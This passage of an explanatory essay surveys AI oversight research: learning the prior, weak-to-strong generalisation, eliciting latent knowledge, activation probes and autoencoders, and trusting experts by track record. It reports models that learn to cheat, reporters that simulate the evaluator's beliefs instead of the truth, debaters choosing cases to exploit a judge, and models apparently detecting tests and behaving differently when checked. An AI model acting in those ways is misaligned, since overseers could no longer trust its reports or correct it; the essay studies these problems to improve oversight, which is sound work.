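$P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any data. $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that a person who accepts the instructions assigns to the correct label *y* for photo *x*, and *D* is the collection of labelled photos. Nobody could answer that many questions, so two models learn to predict people's answers. Once the search has found the best instructions, people use them to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate those people. The models therefore only have to imitate people on questions like those they trained on, while people do the generalizing from snow to grass.

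Suppose the search compares "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" with "a husky is any dog on snow". Both fit the labelled photos equally well, but a person finds the first a thousand times as plausible. The first then scores higher by the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9.

That advantage stays the same as photos are added, while the data counts for more. Snow is easier to spot than a wolf-like face, so labellers might give the right answer 99% probability with the snow rule and 98% with the description. The snow rule would then gain about 0.01 per photo and overtake the description after roughly 680 photos. A better text would describe the dog and add that the huskies in this collection all stand on snow. It would predict the labels as well as the snow rule, and a reader would know not to rely on snow elsewhere. But that text has to be found first, and searching through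 long texts is much harder than training a network.

If the models predict people perfectly and the search succeeds, the result matches what an ideal reasoner with the person's starting beliefs would conclude from all the data. Barnes still calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm. Critics object that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are. Defenders reply that no better source of priors is available, since people who trust a network's prior more than their own can adopt it.

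### When the instructions do not fit in text

The scheme replaces decomposition with the assumption that whatever a model learns can be written in a form that people can both assess and apply. It could still work if *z* were long enough to fill a library, because two debaters could quote the few passages that bear on a question, and a model could generate any requested passage without anyone writing out the rest.

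Barnes sees a bigger problem in knowledge that text may not convey at any reasonable length. For example, showing someone a few huskies probably teaches them what a husky looks like better than a description would. Diagrams could help with dogs because people are very good at processing images, but it is much less clear what would help a person apply instructions about how proteins fold.

She therefore considers letting *z* be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Even a blind labeller could then classify a photo by reading which detectors had responded. But the notes might be wrong, since calling the snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the labelled photos just as well. Barnes hopes people would reject that note after seeing that snow alone activates the detector.

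This check works because the labellers know that a husky has ears. A judge who can't read tissue slides would have no such grounds for rejecting a note that called a staining detector a "damage detector".

Researchers already use a simpler, related method to train language models. In prompt optimisation, one model reads another model's answers and their scores, then rewrites that model's instructions, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* calls this a form of "legible learning", because anything learned has to appear in the instructions. If the model finds a way to cheat, the instructions should describe the cheating. MATS, a research training programme, reports that deleting such passages improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. This is encouraging for strategies that can be written in a prompt, but it doesn't test whether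 a perceptual skill can be written down this way.

A model might also act on knowledge that isn't in the text. A comment on *Notes on learning the prior* suggests restricting the model to the readable knowledge, but notes that this would require something like a method for eliciting latent knowledge.

### Training a strong model on a weak judge's labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn the right lesson from a poor teacher. They trained it on labels from a weaker model, which stood in for the human judge, and called the hoped-for result weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

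$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues typically found about that much recovery on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

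A student model can be more accurate than the judge who labels its training data if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 tissue slides and gets 300 wrong at random. A model that already represents tissue damage can match the 700 correct labels by reporting whether the tissue is damaged, and no simple rule matches the other 300. Training then favours reporting actual damage, so the student is right even where the judge was wrong. But if the judge calls slides damaged based only on whether the staining is dark, the rule "dark means damaged" matches all 1,000 labels, and the student is likely to learn that instead.

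The method therefore assumes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and can't easily learn a pattern in the judge's mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes the first assumption in its theory, where the strong model has some knowledge of each task from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show why pre-training matters in a simplified model, where the true rule and the student are both directions in a space of many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress on a hard rule, even with true labels. If pre-training has brought the student's direction *w* close enough to the true direction $v_*$, learning from weak labels satisfies

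$$\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}(w),\,w-v_*\rangle\;\ge\;\mu\,\lVert w-v_*\rVert^2-\varphi\,\lVert w-v_*\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ is the student's average error against the weak labels, μ measures the pull of the true rule, and φ bounds the teacher's bias. Training moves the student against the gradient, so the student tends to approach the truth whenever the right-hand side is positive, which holds as long as its distance to the truth exceeds φ/μ. Within that distance, the teacher's bias can outweigh the pull and stall progress.

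The calculation guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6° to 6.1° of the truth, depending on the network's design, though in simulations it held for students that started as far as 50° away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved at different stages of pre-training. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pre-training progressed.

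Other work also suggests that early gains run out. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't converge on the true answer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large studies of language models in which adding more labels from the teacher eventually wiped out the student's advantage. A developer would therefore have to know when to stop training on the weak labels.

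In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found much better training methods by letting AI agents do the research. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning earlier methods by hand. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

| Where Wen and colleagues tried the agents' methods | Result |
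|---|---|
| Chat preferences, small models | 0.97 of the gap recovered |
| Mathematics and coding, small models | The best method worked on both, another only on mathematics |
| Chat helpfulness, Claude Sonnet 4 | Up 0.5 points, within the noise |

The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from those labels. They used the scores to choose among methods, so the labels guided the research even though the student didn't train on them. No such score exists for questions that nobody can answer. Wen and colleagues suspect that better ways of drawing out the larger model's opinions would have improved the Sonnet result.

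Burns and colleagues had already identified the most serious difference between such experiments and real oversight. A weak model's mistakes may be hard for a strong model to imitate, while a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may find human mistakes very easy to predict. A developer can compare the two kinds of mistakes on tasks where people err and the truth is known. The results would be evidence for similar tasks, but the judge's mistakes about slides could form a learnable pattern even if those about arithmetic do not.

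### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims more narrowly to get a model to report what it already represents internally. As in the vault example, it is difficult to get a truthful reporter, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls a "direct translator", rather than a human simulator, which reports what people would believe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically, using diagrams that show which facts influence which others. One of their examples resembles the tissue slide. A drone carries a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances, and the AI and the human operator receive the same two feeds. The operator can't interpret the scanner's cloud of points, but the AI can use it to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

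An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable given what it observes. An AI that knows enough about its surroundings is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers wherever people can check them might therefore seem enough.

Two theorems show why it isn't:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. Honest answers would lose reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.
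- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. Both reporters give identical answers in training, so rewards can't separate them.

The second theorem applies to training that favours none of the AI systems that do equally well on the training cases. Real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others. The theorem therefore rules out certainty that training will produce the truthful reporter, but does not show that the simulator is likely. Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 that a penalty on complexity might favour the truthful reporter, but noted that translating from a very strange model of the world could be more complicated than simulating a person.

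*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tells the model during training how good its evaluator is, from poor to excellent, and in use asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model must therefore extrapolate beyond the evaluators it was trained with. It could interpret an "ideal" evaluator as a person with more time and better tools, or as one who approves only true answers, and the training data may not determine which.

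Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and AI describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address ontology identification. They add that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer is hard.

### Looking for truth inside the network

Rewarding answers can't separate the two reporters, so many researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. There is reason to think the activations contain the knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple probes (linear functions of the activations) recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones.

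Contrast-consistent search finds a probe without labels. It records the model's activations for the same question answered "yes" and answered "no", then looks for a probe that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. A probe that tracks truth would do this, because a claim and its negation can't both be true, but so would a probe that tracks what most people believe or what a conservative would say.

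In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method and several others settle on truth when another pattern is more prominent. They used language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were accurate, but most sorted them by political leaning. In another, the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, which drew some methods away from the correct solution.

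They also varied the mix of training examples, and methods designed for an even mix did worse when the mix was uneven. A developer looking for malicious code may face this problem, because 99% or even 100% of the programs in a collection may be harmless. Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements to see whether the methods would be less confident about claims that have no definite answer. No method reliably did well. Training on easy questions with known answers, averaging several probes and combining the approaches helped only partly.

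*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why label-free methods can match training on true labels in some settings. These methods look for the set of answers that fits together best according to the pre-trained model, so the supervision comes from pre-training. They should therefore work when truth is the most coherent pattern the model has learned, which is not guaranteed.

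Another approach translates activations into ordinary language using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers can train these oracles only on activations whose contents they know. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model to explain activations without known answers. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation means, so the description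 can't be checked directly. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions helped researchers trace this to faulty training data, in which questions had been translated into English but the replies were still in other languages.

But reconstruction doesn't require the description to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by starting training from deliberately false descriptions.

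| Measure, for a 7-billion-parameter model | Started from sincere descriptions | Started from false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false descriptions worked almost as well as the sincere ones, perhaps because both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carried most of the information. Anthropic's larger model did better. 64% of its claims about a text's theme were judged plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method invents details. They look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other means. The descriptions can suggest what to investigate, but a judge couldn't accept "this tissue is damaged" based on one description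 alone.

Christiano, who has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is now pursuing a more fundamental approach. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why networks behave as they do in training, and to use these to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere. With such an explanation, researchers might find, for example, that a model answers truthfully only when it classifies its situation as training. Christiano estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. As of December 2026, research on ELK has produced precise definitions and some useful tools, but no method that reliably distinguishes the truthful reporter from the simulator.

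### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A developer could try to teach the AI's knowledge to the judge instead of extracting an answer from the AI. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with the chess-playing version of AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from worse lines it had considered, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed it, then checked whether this student chose better moves in new positions. They kept only concepts that passed this test and were not already well represented in games between people.

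Four of the world's best grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's play | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
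| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved without anyone having to put the concepts into words. But each saw only 36 to 48 positions across the three stages, so a single position changes a stage's score by six to eight percentage points. The fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to one position. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may also have come from getting used to the task.

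The study is still the most direct evidence that people can learn a concept that an AI discovered. Its method relies on the concept being teachable rather than on decomposing it, and the researchers had selected for teachability by discarding concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. Their pupils were also among the people best prepared to understand a new chess idea, and a lay judge might learn nothing from the same positions. AlphaZero could also support each move with a continuation, whereas a pathologist often has only the slide as evidence.

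### Practice when the answers are known

People can learn some perceptual skills in hours. Kellman and Kaiser (1994) gave people who had never flown an hour or two of practice at reading aircraft instruments, with many short trials and immediate feedback. The novices then read the instruments as accurately as experienced pilots who had not used the training, and did so faster.

The pupils don't even need to understand language. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to sort images of breast tissue into benign and malignant, rewarding correct pecks with food. The birds' accuracy rose from 50% to about 85% in roughly two weeks, and they did nearly as well on images they hadn't seen before. Pooling four birds' answers raised accuracy to 99%. The pigeons failed at a harder task, judging suspicious masses on mammograms. They learned to classify the training images but not new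 ones, which suggests that they had memorised the training set.

A judge who can't read tissue slides today could perhaps learn to read some kinds within weeks, which would close the tacit gap for those kinds. Harder cases may take much longer, just as chick sexers need years to master rare types of chick. A developer can measure progress by testing the judge on new slides.

This training uses feedback instead of decomposition, and feedback requires known answers, such as the pathologists' diagnoses that the pigeons' trainers already had. If an AI could see a kind of damage that no person had ever identified, its own labels would be the only source of feedback. A judge who learned to reproduce those labels on new slides would know that the AI was responding to something visible and consistent, but not that it was damage, because an AI that consistently called dark staining "damage" could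 train the judge just as successfully.

### Goldman's two experts

People often rely on experts whose skills they don't share. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how they can do this sensibly. In his central problem, a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree, without knowing enough to assess their reasons.

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. A novice may not understand an argument but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. This is some evidence, though a smooth speaker can fake it. Agreement among other experts counts for little if they all defer to the same teacher.

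Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice who can't judge a claim when it is made can sometimes check it later. Only someone who knows astronomy can work out that there will be an eclipse in a particular town on a particular date, but on that date anyone in the town can see whether it happens. If an astronomer has predicted many eclipses correctly, the novice has good reason to trust the next prediction without following the calculation.

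A judge can use an expert's learned intuition without knowing how it works by relying on the expert's track record. As with the held-back scans, the judge must assume that the next case resembles the past ones. On that assumption, if the expert was right in all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the judge can be 95% confident that the expert's error rate is below 1%. PAC verification extends this idea to show that a predictor is close to the best available.

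*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting a person's intuitions. The environment must contain regularities that cues can reveal, and the person must have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on these conditions. They also agreed that people's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to accuracy.

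Goldman's problem is harder when the experts are AI debaters, because Alice and Bob are often two copies of one model, with the same training, biases and track record. The judge may know that the model is right 95% of the time when it answers freely, but this doesn't show which copy is right when the rules require them to disagree.

### Rare, delayed and chosen cases

A model can have a good overall record and still fail on the cases that matter most. If one compound in a thousand is dangerous, a model that calls every compound safe is right 99.9% of the time. To find out whether a model recognises dangerous compounds, the judge needs its record on those compounds alone. Even if the model never misses one, it takes 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 90%, and finding 29 would mean testing about 29,000 random compounds. A developer can collect dangerous examples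 deliberately, but only of kinds that someone already knows about. There is no record for events that have never happened, such as an AI system seizing control of a company.

Delay is a different problem. A developer may replace a model many times before anyone can check its first predictions about slow-acting compounds. The judge could rely on early signs, such as changes in an animal's blood after a month, but the record would then measure how well the model predicts those signs, and someone would still have to show that the signs predict the harm.

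Statistical guarantees also fail when someone chooses the cases. A debater who knows where an intuition goes wrong can bring only those cases to the judge, just as it can exploit the judge's own predictable mistakes. The judge can reduce this danger by picking cases at random, but questions that matter usually arise from a particular decision rather than a random draw.

The model may also behave differently when it expects someone to check. Friedl and colleagues' simulator, like an honest model, would produce an honest record on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, which suggests a model may be able to tell some checked cases from unchecked ones.

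Even a model that can't tell them apart could fail too rarely for the failures to show up in the record. Suppose it gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, chosen at random. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 checks without a mistake, but a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer in its next 10,000. The judge could rely on such a record when a single wrong answer does limited harm, as with most tissue slides, but not when it would be a catastrophe.
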